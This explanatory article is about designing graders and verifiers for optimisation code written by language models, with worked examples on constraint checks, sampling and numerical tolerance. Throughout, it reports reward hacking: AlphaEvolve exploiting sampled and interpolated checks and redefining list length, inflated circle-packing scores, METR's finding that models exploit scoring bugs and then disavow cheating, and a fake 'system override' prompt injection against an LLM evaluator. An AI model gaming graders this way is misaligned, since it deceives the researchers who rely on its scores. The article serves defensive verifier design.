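# How strictly to check constraints when grading optimisation code written by language models

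## How programs written by a language model are graded

Solving an optimisation problem means finding the best of many permitted arrangements, such as the shortest delivery routes, the earliest finish for a set of jobs or the densest packing of circles in a square. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write programs that search for such arrangements, often hundreds for a single problem. Nobody reads them all, so another program, the grader, runs the model's code, checks whether its answers obey the problem's rules and scores their quality. Researchers use these scores to rank models, to choose which programs to develop further and to train new models, so an error in the grader can affect much more than the score of one answer.

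### A delivery round in numbers

A van that holds 8 crates starts at a depot and may return there to reload. Customer A, 3 km north of the depot, wants 4 crates. Customer C, 4 km east of the depot, wants 3. Customer B wants 5 and lives at the fourth corner of the rectangle formed by the depot, A and C, which is 4 km from A, 3 km from C and 5 km from the depot in a straight line. Each customer must receive the whole order in one visit, and the dispatcher wants the van to drive as few kilometres as possible.

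These data make up one instance of the routing problem; other addresses and orders would make another. A candidate solution is the answer that a program returns for one instance, in this case a list of trips. It is feasible if it satisfies every constraint, and the objective is the quantity to minimise (or, in other problems, maximise) among the feasible solutions. With three customers, a person can go through the plans by hand:

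| Plan | Crates on each trip | Distance | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C in one trip | 12 | 14 km | no |
| A alone, then B and C | 4 and 8 | 18 km | yes |
| A and B, then C alone | 9 and 3 | 20 km | no |
| A and C, then B alone | 7 and 5 | 22 km | yes |
| Three separate trips | 4, 5 and 3 | 24 km | yes |

The right answer is 18 km. The shortest plan in the table overloads the van by half, but a grader that measured distance without checking the load would rank it first. If the grader also didn't check that every customer gets a delivery, it would rank a plan that leaves the van at the depot first.

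### One program's path through HeuriGym

*HeuriGym* (2025), a benchmark from researchers at Cornell, Harvard and NVIDIA, sets language models nine optimisation problems from fields such as chip design, biology and logistics. One of them, pickup and delivery with time windows, is a harder version of the delivery round in which the van must collect each load before dropping it off and serve each stop during its set hours.

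The model receives a description of the problem in words and mathematical notation, the format of the input and output files, and an empty Python function to fill in. The prompt also gives the limits of eight processor cores and, for this problem, 60 seconds per instance. It contains no hint about which algorithm to use.

HeuriGym first checks whether the model's program runs, which means that its libraries load and it can read and write files. The program must then produce a non-empty output in the prescribed format before time runs out. If it does, a piece of code specific to the problem, called the verifier, tests the candidate solution against each constraint and records a message for any that fails. A separate piece of code, the evaluator, computes the cost. In the delivery round, the evaluator would correctly report 14 km for the overloaded van, since the van would drive that far, and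 the verifier would reject the plan. The grader consists of the verifier, the evaluator, the rule that turns their results into a score, and the code that runs everything.

HeuriGym tested nine models from late 2024 to mid-2025, and most of the failures came at the verifier. On the first attempt, programs written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high ran on every instance and gave well-formed output on 93% of them, but produced feasible solutions for only 53%. Ten rounds of revision raised the feasible share to 75%. On global routing, which plans the paths of wires across a chip, three of the models eventually produced well-formed output for every instance, but none of it was feasible. A grader that stopped at the format check would have given all three full marks for validity. These models are now old, and their success rates are a poor guide to those of current models, but a program must still run and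 produce well-formed output before its solution can be checked for feasibility.

The model revises its program using diagnostic feedback, which is any information the grader provides beyond a score. After each round, HeuriGym adds the program, the record of its run, the verifier's result and the cost to the prompt. The new prompt instructs the model to repair the program if any test case failed, or to improve the algorithm if all passed. The feedback comes from five small demonstration instances per problem, while the final result comes from held-out instances on which the model gets no feedback during development. The held-out instances are at least ten times larger, so storing good answers to the demonstration instances would not improve a program's final result. HeuriGym then combines feasibility and cost into a single index.

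### Why checking is cheap

Even if one van can carry everything, a round with 20 customers can be driven in about 2.4 billion billion orders. No known method quickly finds the best order for every such problem. Computer scientists call these problems NP-hard, which means that a fast exact method for one of them would give fast methods for a vast family of others. Checking a proposed route is quick, because the grader only has to confirm that it includes all 20 customers, add up the crates and sum 21 distances. One HeuriGym problem, dividing a neural network's work among several chips, has instances with around 10 to the power of 65,000 possible answers, but the grader only has to check the one the program returned.

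Optimisation programs can be graded automatically without anyone knowing the optimum. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions Can Improve LLMs* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) bases a training method on this. Several programs run on the same hidden instances, and the grader discards invalid outputs and compares the rest by their objective values. A school exam or an ordinary programming test, by contrast, needs somebody to work out the correct answers beforehand.

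Quick checks have limits. A verifier that samples a finite number of points can only approximate a constraint that covers infinitely many, such as the requirement that a function stay positive everywhere. The objective may also be a proxy for something that takes far longer to measure. HeuriGym acknowledges this about its scientific problems, where the final test of a solution is a physical experiment.

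### Two ways to be wrong

A false acceptance occurs when the grader passes a solution or program that breaks the intended requirements, as with the overloaded van. A false rejection occurs when the grader fails one that meets them. For example, if the verifier's programmer typed "less than 8" instead of "at most 8" for the van's capacity, the verifier would reject the best plan, because its trip to B and C carries exactly 8 crates. The 22 km plan would then win, and the scores would look normal.

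Specification gaming, or reward hacking, means scoring well on a grader's literal criteria without achieving what its designer wanted. It often works through a false acceptance, but it can also occur when a program returns feasible routes every time, if its score depends on quirks of the particular test instances.

The damage a flaw in the grader does depends on how people use the grader. A benchmark uses it to measure a model that gets one or a few attempts. A gap in the verifier then matters if the model's program is wrong in a way the verifier misses, whether by accident or because the model searched for the gap. The result is an incorrect ranking, which harms anyone who relies on it, but the benchmark does not build anything further on the faulty program.

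### Selection in evolutionary search

Evolutionary program search puts much more pressure on the grader. A language model repeatedly rewrites programs, and the best-scoring ones become the starting points for the next round. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025). Its user supplies a problem statement, a simple starting program and an evaluation function that the system cannot modify (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 2026). This function, which runs a program and returns its score, is what the benchmark builders would call the whole grader.

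The loop then runs without the user. It picks a parent from a database of earlier programs, favouring high scores, and puts the parent's code into a prompt. The language model proposes a change, the evaluation function runs the changed program, and the database stores the program with its score. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, mostly using it to evolve programs that search for better constructions. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, so one slow, compute-intensive call to the language model leads to millions of quick trials.

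OpenEvolve is an open-source system with the same design. Hugging Face's *OpenEvolve* lists its parts as a prompt sampler, a group of language models, a pool of evaluators and a program database. Both systems keep several separate populations, or islands, and occasionally copy the top programs from one to another to stop the search from settling too early on one idea.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) points out that a single program with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread its trick through the population. This could happen quickly under the paper's own settings, which are taken from OpenEvolve. Each island holds at most five programs, and 70% of the time the parent comes from the top fifth by score. On a full island the top fifth is one program, so a top-ranked program with an inflated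 score would be the parent in about 70% of rounds. The periodic copying would then carry it to neighbouring islands.

The test problem was to place 26 circles in a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best valid results are about 2.636. When the stronger of the two models ran without a step to detect cheating, the highest recorded score exceeded ten billion. A score that high is easy to recognise as fake, but a fake score of 2.64 would have looked like a new record.

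Evolutionary search can also exploit a grader that scores every program correctly. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) rescored programs that four such systems had evolved for programming contests, using the contests' private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems scored. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's program improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests, while OpenEvolve's gained 1,606. The sample was only 30 pairs of run and problem, but it is enough to show why a search should end with a test on held-out instances.

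### Reward in training

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several programs for a task, the grader scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights so that it becomes more likely to write programs like the high-scoring ones. The model can therefore learn to repeat a flaw that raises a program's score, even on later tasks, whereas in an evolutionary search the flaw stays in one database of programs.

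A check that seems adequate for measurement may fail once it is used as a reward. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents that carry out tasks with software tools, reports such a failure. An agent trained against an early version of the benchmark's verifier learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complicated strings of code. These overwhelmed the language model that did part of the checking, and it passed answers it should have failed. Adding a check on style stopped this. The task was not an optimisation problem, and a language model judge is easier to confuse than an arithmetic check. The case is therefore better evidence that training can expose flaws in a verifier than of how often verifiers of routes or schedules would fail.

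### Three kinds of false acceptance

Some false acceptances come from honest mistakes that the grader misses. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on elementary Python exercises with about three tests each, and compared the verdicts with those of about 105 further tests per exercise. In 2,821 cases in the main experiment, the three-test grader rewarded a program that failed the larger set. An audit under written rules attributed 48% of these cases to wrong code rather than to artefacts of the tests. The wrong programs looked like sincere attempts. They were as common at the first training steps as later on, and the untrained model made the same mistakes. A test suite that accepts a particular wrong program will also accept it every time.

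Blind search finds other gaps in verifiers. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit verifiers that tested a condition such as positivity only in a discrete approximation. A function that dips below zero between two test points passes such a check. If the dip improves the objective, the program that produced it scores higher and becomes a parent for later programs, which produce more dips. This selection works the same way whether or not the language model detects the gap.

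Honest bugs and gaps found by blind search don't require intent, but a model may also know of a gap and use it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes such cases. Models from several developers exploited bugs in the scoring code or subverted the set-up of the task, although they showed awareness that users did not want this and disavowed cheating when asked. The disavowal shows that a model can recognise the trick as cheating, but it is weaker evidence of what the model was doing when it wrote the code. The model's reasoning during the task would be better evidence of that.

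It is hard to tell whether an evolutionary search is exploiting a grader blindly or knowingly when the mutations come from a language model that can read the problem statement. Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments and found that reward hacking was a frequent failure. One participant reported that the system had defined a new type of list and changed what its length meant. Code like that seems unlikely to be accidental, but the search would have kept it for a high score either way.

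In the circle-packing runs, a second language model reviewed the candidates and flagged about 8% of the stronger model's programs as hacks in one configuration and 17% in another. It flagged none of the smaller model's programs. The smaller model wrote fewer programs, about a hundred per run, but at the 8% rate about eight of them should have been hacks. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. This result is tentative because each configuration had only two runs, and the flags, which are based on what the code does, don't show why the model wrote it.

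## What a constraint check covers and what it misses

Many of the verifier gaps that a program can exploit, by accident or by design, come from ordinary programming mistakes. The delivery round is a big enough example to show them. Its verifier first parses the program's text output into a list of trips. It then checks the structure of that list, for instance that every entry names a real customer. Finally, it tests every constraint on the trips and returns a verdict.

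### From raw output to a verdict

A parser that skips lines it cannot read turns a garbled answer into a shorter one. If the line with the trip to B and C is garbled, the remaining plan is a 6 km drive to A and back. An empty output is worse, because a loop that checks each trip for overloading finds nothing wrong in an empty list. The evaluator then reports a distance of 0 km, which is shorter than any valid plan.

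Counting the stops does not solve this. A plan that stops at A twice on one trip and at C on another never delivers to B, but it has the right number of stops and legal loads of 8 and 3 crates. It is 14 km long, 4 km shorter than the best valid plan. A verifier that collects the stops into a set, which keeps one copy of each customer, would detect that B is missing but not that A appears twice. An extra stop rarely helps in routing, but in a problem like packing the most valuable items into a suitcase, a program can gain by listing the best item twice. Sorting the stops and comparing them with the sorted list of customers catches missing, duplicated and invented customers in one step.

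A constraint check can miss a violation when a value is NaN ("not a number"), which computers use for the result of undefined operations such as infinity minus infinity. Any test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than something is false. For example, a typical verifier for the problem of placing 26 circles in a square rejects a packing if a circle crosses an edge, or if the distance between two centres is smaller than the sum of the radii. If a circle has a radius of 1,000 and NaN for both coordinates of its centre, every comparison involving its position is false, so the verifier finds no violation and the evaluator adds 1,000 to the score. The verifier can catch this if it instead accepts a packing only when every distance is at least the sum of the radii. A separate check that every number is finite is safer, because it does not depend on how each test is written.

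The last step can also fail, for example if the verifier crashes on an odd input and the surrounding code treats the absence of a recorded violation as a pass. The grader then accepts any answer that causes a crash. The default verdict should therefore be failure, and a pass should require that every test ran to the end. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve that can also train its model during the search. The system distinguishes programs that return no solution, because they crash or run out of time, from programs whose solution fails the validity check. Its evaluation code sits in a file that the evolving program cannot change, and it reads the solution from another file that the program writes. Without that separation, a program could pass by rewriting the check.

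Some graders make a constraint impossible to break, so they don't need to test it. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026) gives the example of packing equal circles. The program submits only the centres, and the grader computes the largest common radius that fits, which is the smaller of the shortest distance from a centre to an edge and half the shortest distance between two centres. Because the grader sets the radius, the circles cannot overlap. Georgiev and colleagues sometimes repaired answers instead, moving points outside the permitted region to its boundary. Repair avoids rejecting a nearly valid answer, but the grader must then score and save the repaired solution, since the original is still invalid.

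### Requirements that never reach the code

A carefully programmed verifier can still leave out a rule. In the delivery round, each customer must receive the whole order in one visit. A verifier that only adds up the crates each customer receives would also accept split orders. With customers A, B and C this makes no difference, because no split plan is shorter than 18 km. But suppose three next-door neighbours live 10 km from the depot and want 5 crates each. Under the rule, the van must make three trips, totalling 60 km, but splitting one order reduces this to two trips and 40 km. A missing rule can go unnoticed through a lot of testing, until the tests include an instance where breaking it gives a better solution.

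Georgiev and colleagues set up one experiment with this kind of mismatch. The task, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on an n × n grid while leaving exactly one uncovered square in each row and column. They prompted AlphaEvolve for a construction that works for every n, but their evaluator tested only values of n that are perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the optimum for those values, and its results for other sizes were inconsistent.

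Bérczi treats the evaluation code as the mathematical specification of an experiment. The test set, the definition of a valid output and the score define the target of the search, so changing any of them changes what the result means. The project used about ten runs per problem, each lasting between a few hours and two days. One long run would have been less useful, because Bérczi needed the breaks to close loopholes that the previous run had exposed.

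One such loophole was in the program's input. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-ups in Positive Characteristic*, used AlphaEvolve to search for a ranking function, a formula that assigns a value to each stage of a step-by-step process. If the value keeps falling and cannot fall forever, the process must end. In the first few runs, programs exploited data that tracked the progress of the process, such as a count of the geometric objects created so far. Subtracting such a count from a constant can produce falling values regardless of the geometry. Bérczi restricted the input and added a test that identical inputs give identical outputs.

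A later program had no violations on any of the 71 test cases. Bérczi then found a counterexample to a conjecture based on that program, and extended the benchmark to 100 deliberately difficult cases, including counterexamples. A new program passed all 100. This is better evidence, but it doesn't prove that the program satisfies the constraints for every case in the infinite family.

### When sample points stand in for the whole

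The same difficulty arises with a single candidate solution when it is a function, because a verifier can test it at only finitely many points. Georgiev and colleagues call AlphaEvolve's exploitation of such checks a "cheating phenomenon". They say loopholes also come from unreliable answers by cheap language models used inside the evaluator.

The first problem the mathematicians tried was to find a function that overlaps strongly with shifted copies of itself. AlphaEvolve could submit any function, and the scoring code estimated the overlap by numerical integration, which uses the function's values at finitely many points. Every time, the system eventually submitted a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and got an impossibly high score. In hindsight, the mathematicians would have accepted only step functions with bounded heights and fixed step widths.

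In a problem about networks, the flaw was in how the evaluator joined the sample points. The task was to find the smallest share of all possible triangles that a network must contain, given its share of all possible links. The answer is a curve that mathematicians already knew. AlphaEvolve submitted 100 networks, each giving a point on or above the curve. The evaluator joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, with a smaller area earning a better score. But parts of the true curve bulge upwards, and a straight line between two points on such a part runs below it. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much area as possible, and the measured area was smaller than the area under the true curve.

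The mathematicians noticed the error because they knew the answer. On an open problem, the same score could have been mistaken for a discovery. Their fix relied on the fact that the curve never falls as the share of links grows and never rises with a slope of more than 3. From each submitted point, the new evaluator drew a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right, then measured the region below all the lines. This region always contains everything under the true curve, so its area is never smaller than the true area. With this evaluator, the search converged to the correct answer.

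Checking only a sample of points can make a program's result look better than it is when a condition must hold everywhere, but not when a single point is enough to prove the result. One problem asked for a polynomial whose minimum absolute value on a circle is as large as possible. The smallest sampled value is never below the true minimum, so sampling can overstate the score but never understate it, and Georgiev and colleagues rechecked the results on a finer set of points. They also searched for a counterexample to Schmeisser's conjecture, which implies that every point in a certain region of the plane lies within distance 1 of at least one of a polynomial's critical points. A single point farther away would refute the conjecture, so testing only some of the points could miss a counterexample but could not create a false one.

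A rigorous check can be practical even when a constraint is hard to verify. In the moving sofa problem, the goal is to find the largest shape that can get round a corner in a corridor. A shape that fits at every position checked might still cut through a wall as it moves from one position to the next. For a three-dimensional version, Georgiev and colleagues broke the path into very small movements and counted only small cells that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. This guaranteed a volume of at least 1.81, compared with their best estimate of 1.84. The guaranteed volume was still larger than the estimated volumes of the two earlier candidates, 1.74 and 1.77.

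Other safeguards can exclude valid answers. When AlphaEvolve searched for seven infinitely long cylinders that all touch one another, it could have exploited numerical inaccuracies by making cylinders nearly parallel. The evaluator therefore required every contact to lie within a cube of side 100. A valid arrangement with a contact outside the cube would fail, although the original problem has no such limit.

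In one logic puzzle, relying on a language model led the evaluator to underrate a correct strategy and later reward an attack on the evaluator itself. The evolved programs had to find a $110 prize by questioning guards, who were played by a cheap language model. A logically perfect strategy earned only $83 on average because the model got convoluted questions wrong. In its notes, AlphaEvolve then proposed "prompt injection", which means writing text that overrides a model's instructions. A fake announcement of a system override eventually earned the full $110 every time. Intent is clearer here than in most cases because AlphaEvolve named the trick in its notes before the program used it.

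### A guarantee between the grid points

The weakness of a sampled check fits in one formula:

f(x) = c + A·cos(2πnx), with 0 < c < A.

Suppose f(x) = c + A cos(2πnx), with A > c > 0, and a verifier tests whether f is non-negative between 0 and 1 by evaluating it at the grid points k/n, where k runs from 0 to n. The cosine is 1 at every grid point, so f equals c + A there and passes the test. Halfway between neighbouring points the cosine is −1, and f equals c − A, which is negative. With c = 1 and A = 3, f is 4 at every grid point but falls to −2 between them, and it is negative on about 39% of the interval. A finer grid does not help if the program can choose a new n to match it.

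Random test points would quickly reveal that this function goes negative. The chance that ten of them all miss the negative stretches is less than 1%. Random points are much less likely to find a narrow dip. If a dip takes up a millionth of the interval, a thousand random points have only about a 0.1% chance of hitting it.

A limit on how fast f can change gives a real guarantee. Suppose |f′| ≤ L everywhere and neighbouring grid points are a distance h apart. Every x then lies within h/2 of some grid point g. By the mean value theorem, the values of f at x and g differ by at most L times the distance between them, so

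f(x) ≥ f(g) − L·|x − g| ≥ f(g) − Lh/2.

If f(g) ≥ Lh/2 at every grid point, then f(x) ≥ 0 for every x. For the cosine example, L = 2πnA and h = 1/n, so the grid values would have to reach πA, or about 3.14A. They equal c + A, which is less than 2A, so the verifier now rejects the function.

The stricter test also rejects some valid functions. With c = 1.5A, f never drops below 0.5A, but the test rejects it because its grid values of 2.5A are under the threshold. A grid eight times as fine lowers the threshold to about 0.39A, and the function passes because its lowest value on that grid is 0.5A.

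A finer grid helps little when a function touches zero, because the grid value next to that point will almost always be below the threshold. This matters because optimal solutions often lie at the limit of a constraint. If the problem permits it, the grader can require f ≥ 0 at the grid points, add Lh/2 to the whole function and score the result, which is certain to be non-negative. A finer grid makes this addition smaller.

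L must come from a proof, because it can't be worked out from the grid values. In the cosine example those values are all equal, so an estimate of L based on the differences between neighbours would be zero. But if programs have to submit f as a list of coefficients aₖ for terms of the form aₖ·cos(2πkx), the verifier can use 2π times the sum of k·|aₖ| as a safe L. Step functions don't need an L, because one value per step describes the function completely. How much a verifier can guarantee therefore depends on the format in which programs submit their answers.

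### An absolute value in the wrong place

A restricted format does not help if the formula is wrong. Wang and colleagues found errors of this kind, which they call typos, in AlphaEvolve's published evaluation code for the third autocorrelation inequality. The problem concerns functions f that may take negative values. For each number t, g(t) is the integral of f(x)f(t − x) over all x. The aim is to make the largest absolute value of g as small as possible relative to the square of the integral of f. Each function a search finds proves an upper bound on a mathematical constant, and smaller upper bounds are better.

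The code took the maximum of g first and the absolute value afterwards. If g takes the values −5, 1 and 2, the correct formula gives 5 and the code gives 2. A function could therefore produce large negative values of g without any penalty. If f is never negative, neither is g, and the two formulas agree, so testing the code on non-negative functions would not have revealed the error.

AlphaEvolve reported a bound of 1.4557, slightly better than an earlier bound of 1.4581 from the mathematical literature. Wang and colleagues put the functions behind both bounds into the correct formula and got substantially higher values. Both bounds are for a different problem. The search minimised the formula in its evaluator, so it did not cheat.

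The error also distorts comparisons between systems. The best ThetaEvolve run reached 1.4930 with the corrected formula, which looks clearly worse than the 1.4557 obtained with the incorrect one. Georgiev and colleagues list the two versions as separate problems. For the corrected version, they give an earlier record of 1.4993 and an AlphaEvolve result of 1.4688, so ThetaEvolve's result beats the earlier record but falls short of AlphaEvolve's.

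### A formal specification as the verifier

Anyone who writes a verifier by hand must turn each rule into a procedure, and can make a mistake in any loop or comparison. *Learning to Solve and Optimize by Evolving Code* (Semmelrock, Strizzolo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the procedure with a formal specification. Its tool, CheckMate, plugs into OpenEvolve. The user describes the problem in ordinary language for the model that writes the programs, and separately defines a correct solution in a formal language. For the delivery round, one line of the specification would be the rule that the crates on any trip add up to at most 8.

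An established solver then applies the specification. CheckMate can use clingo, which works with logical rules, or IBM's CP Optimizer, which specialises in scheduling. Such solvers normally search for a solution, but in CheckMate the candidate solution already fixes every decision, so the solver only determines whether the rules hold. The specification therefore doesn't need the hints and shortcuts that experts often add to speed up the search.

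CheckMate runs a program on an instance, checks the syntax of its output, passes the result to the solver and computes a score. If any of the first three stages fails, CheckMate marks the instance "incorrect" and gives the model an explanation. After three incorrect verdicts in a row, it stops and counts the remaining instances as incorrect, so that stopping early doesn't improve the program's score.

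Semmelrock and colleagues tested the method on three industrial problems, two of them from Siemens. In house configuration, a simplified model of fitting electronic modules into frames and racks, a program assigns up to 30,000 things to cabinets and the cabinets to rooms. In combined configuration, derived from tasks such as designing railway safety systems, it must solve five hard subproblems together. The third problem is to schedule metal cutting at the steel company voestalpine by assigning up to 1,000 jobs to machines and workers. The schedule should minimise lateness first, then energy use, then total time.

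The researchers ran the evolutionary search four times per problem and compared the resulting programs with a solver run on its own. Each had ten minutes per instance.

| Problem | Test instances | Solved by the solver alone | Solved by the weakest and best evolved programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| House configuration | 36 | 28% | 100% and 100% |
| Combined configuration | 79 | 65% | 82% and 89% |
| Metal-cutting schedule | 36 | 61% | 100% and 100% |

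The evolved programs' advantage came from the large and hard instances. On schedules with at least 200 jobs, the best evolved program did on average 49% better than CP Optimizer on lateness. Clingo solved all the easy combined configuration instances, while the best evolved program solved 93% of them. Together, the four evolved programs solved all 99 instances of the original benchmark, which Semmelrock and colleagues believe nobody had done before. The comparison is with general-purpose solvers, so it does not show how the programs would compare with heuristics experts had hand-tuned for the same task.

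On two of the three problems, checking took longer than solving. The best house configuration program took 0.08 seconds per instance on average, while the check took about 3 seconds on average and up to 18. For the metal-cutting schedule, solving took about 1.3 seconds on average and checking about 1.9. These times are still short enough for a company to check every answer before using it, which is worthwhile because CheckMate verifies individual solutions and does not prove that the program is correct. Even the best combined configuration program failed on 11% of the test instances.

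CheckMate also assumes that every training instance has a solution. A program's report that none exists counts as a failure. Confirming such a report would require the exhaustive search that the solver avoids when it only checks a given answer.

The process also never tests the specification itself. If its author forgot the rule against split orders, clingo would accept split orders on every instance. If the specification contained a rule missing from the plain-language description, CheckMate would reject programs that followed the description exactly. Running the solver alone on the same specification would not expose either mistake, because its answers would follow the same faulty rules. The risk is smaller for a published specification that other researchers have used, such as the one for combined configuration, than for one written for a new task. It is larger if a language model translates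 the problem into formal rules, since the translation may be wrong in ways the solver cannot detect.

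## How much numerical tolerance to allow

A specification can state every constraint correctly without saying how precisely a solution must satisfy it. Computers round most fractions, so a verifier that requires exact compliance will reject some valid answers. Many graders therefore allow a tolerance, which is the amount by which a candidate solution may violate a constraint and still count as feasible. A search that selects for high scores tends to use up this tolerance, so the designer of a grader needs to know how much the tolerance can add to a score.

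### Rounding at the limit of a constraint

Most programs store numbers in double precision, a format that keeps about 16 significant digits. It represents numbers as sums of powers of two, so it cannot store 0.1 exactly, just as a third cannot be written exactly as a decimal. Suppose a van may carry 0.3 tonnes and the plan assigns it parcels of 0.1 and 0.2 tonnes. In double precision the sum is 0.30000000000000004, which is more than the stored value of 0.3, so the verifier rejects a legal load.

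This happens often in optimisation, because the best solutions usually lie at the limit of some constraint. The kissing number problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions the answer is 12, and one arrangement puts the spheres in the directions (±1, ±1, 0), (±1, 0, ±1) and (0, ±1, ±1). Any two directions must be at least 60° apart. When the vectors are scaled to length 1, this means that the inner product of any two (the sum of the products of their coordinates) is at most 0.5. In this arrangement, 24 of the 66 pairs reach exactly 0.5.

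To give the vectors length 1, a program can write each non-zero coordinate as √0.5. In double precision, the result for those 24 pairs is then 0.5000000000000001, so a verifier with zero tolerance rejects an arrangement that mathematicians have known for centuries. If the program writes the same coordinates as 1/√2, the result is 0.4999999999999999 and the arrangement passes.

Rounding errors of this kind are tiny, and in a short calculation a tolerance of 10⁻¹² would cover them easily. The larger tolerances common in practice come from the way solvers work. A solver for nonlinear problems approaches a solution in steps and stops when the remaining violation is small enough. Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, give 10⁻⁶ as the typical relative tolerance, which is about ten billion times the rounding error of a single operation.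 A program that calls such a solver and returns its output unchanged may fail a stricter check, even if the answer needs only a minute correction. (Code for graphics processors often uses formats with only about three digits, for which even 10⁻⁶ is far too strict.)

### Absolute, relative and scaled tolerances

For a constraint g(x) ≤ b, an absolute tolerance τ accepts any x with g(x) ≤ b + τ. Its effect depends on the unit. A tolerance of 0.001 on a capacity of 8 tonnes allows an extra kilogram, but if the data give the capacity as 8,000 kg, the same tolerance allows an extra gram.

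A relative tolerance ρ accepts a solution when g(x) ≤ b + ρ|b|. With ρ = 0.001, the van may carry 8 kg too much, whichever unit the limit is written in. This rule gives no allowance when b is zero, as when the goods entering a warehouse minus the goods leaving it must equal zero. Many verifiers therefore add an absolute allowance to the relative one. The relative part can grow large without anyone noticing. On a budget of 50 million euros, a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁶ allows an overspend of 50 euros.

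Solvers often rescale a problem before they start, multiplying constraints by constants so that all the coefficients have similar sizes. If a solver divides a constraint by 1,000 and then accepts a violation of 10⁻⁶, the violation in the original units is 0.001. When a solver reports that a solution is feasible, it may therefore have checked only the rescaled constraints. The verifier should recompute every constraint from the original data.

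Rewriting a constraint also changes how much violation a given tolerance allows. Berthold and colleagues test whether two circles overlap by comparing squared distances, as many modellers do, to avoid a square root. In a packing of 26 circles in a unit square, the radii average about 0.1, so the centres of touching circles are about 0.2 apart. A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ on the squared distance then allows an overlap of about 10⁻⁶/(2 × 0.2), or 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. The effect is much stronger near zero. The requirement x = 0, written as x² ≤ 0 with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, lets x reach 0.001.

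### What a tolerance is worth to an optimiser

Suppose a program maximises f(x) subject to the constraints gᵢ(x) ≤ bᵢ. Let V(τ) be the best value it can reach if it may exceed the limit of constraint i by τᵢ. The shadow price λᵢ of a constraint is the rate at which V rises as τᵢ increases from zero. For small tolerances, therefore,

V(τ) − V(0) ≈ Σ λᵢτᵢ.

A constraint with room to spare has a shadow price of zero, since relaxing it changes nothing.

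For example, a trader fills a van with sand and bark. The van holds 8 cubic metres and may carry 8 tonnes. A cubic metre of sand weighs 1.5 tonnes and earns 50 euros, while a cubic metre of bark weighs 0.5 tonnes and earns 30 euros. The best load is 4 cubic metres of each, which reaches both limits and earns 320 euros. With one more cubic metre of space, the trader could replace half a cubic metre of sand with one and a half of bark and earn 20 euros more at the same weight. With one more tonne of permitted weight, the trader could replace a cubic metre of bark with one of sand and also earn 20 euros more. These gains are the shadow prices of the two constraints, so a tolerance of 0.001 on each is worth 4 cents in total.

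In convex problems, Σλᵢτᵢ is an upper bound on the gain as well as an estimate. A maximisation problem is convex if the average of two feasible solutions is always feasible and scores at least the average of their scores, and if relaxing the limits does not destroy this property. Under mild conditions, a feasible optimum x* of such a problem also maximises

f(x) − Σ λᵢ(gᵢ(x) − bᵢ)

over all x, including those that violate constraints. At x* the sum is zero, because each constraint either sits at its limit or has a price of zero. The maximum of the whole expression is therefore V(0). Any x that the tolerance admits satisfies gᵢ(x) − bᵢ ≤ τᵢ, and shadow prices are never negative, so

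f(x) ≤ V(0) + Σ λᵢ(gᵢ(x) − bᵢ) ≤ V(0) + Σ λᵢτᵢ.

For a minimisation problem, the same argument gives a limit on how far a tolerance can lower the objective value. If a grader penalises violations instead of rejecting them, shadow prices also determine how large the penalty must be to deter them.

In problems with yes-or-no decisions, which are not convex, a tiny tolerance can change the objective value a lot. Suppose two neighbours live 10 km from the depot, each wants 4.0000004 tonnes in a single visit, and the van holds 8 tonnes. The van must make two trips, a total of 40 km. Together the orders exceed the limit by only 0.0000008 tonnes, so a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ tonnes lets the van take both at once and cuts the distance to 20 km. If all orders and capacities are whole numbers of crates, any tolerance below one crate has no effect. A designer who controls the test instances can prevent such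 jumps by rounding the data and keeping the tolerance smaller than the rounding step.

### The 26 circles

Packing 26 circles in a unit square isn't a convex problem either, but elementary geometry still bounds how much a tolerance can add to the score, which is the sum of the radii. Suppose the verifier lets each circle stick out of the square, and each pair of circles overlap, by up to τ. If we shrink every radius by τ, a circle that stuck out by τ just touches the edge, and two circles that overlapped by τ have a gap of τ between them. The packing then meets every constraint without any tolerance, and its score has fallen by 26τ. A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ can therefore add at most 2.6 × 10⁻⁵.

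The exact gain is smaller. If we shrink every radius by only τ/2, no circles overlap and none sticks out by more than τ/2, so the packing fits strictly inside a square of side 1 + τ. Dividing all lengths by 1 + τ brings it back to the unit square. The same steps in reverse turn any strict packing into one that uses the tolerance fully. If V is the best strict sum, the best sum under the tolerance is therefore

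(1 + τ)V + 13τ.

With V close to 2.636, the gain is about 15.6τ, or 1.56 × 10⁻⁵ for a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

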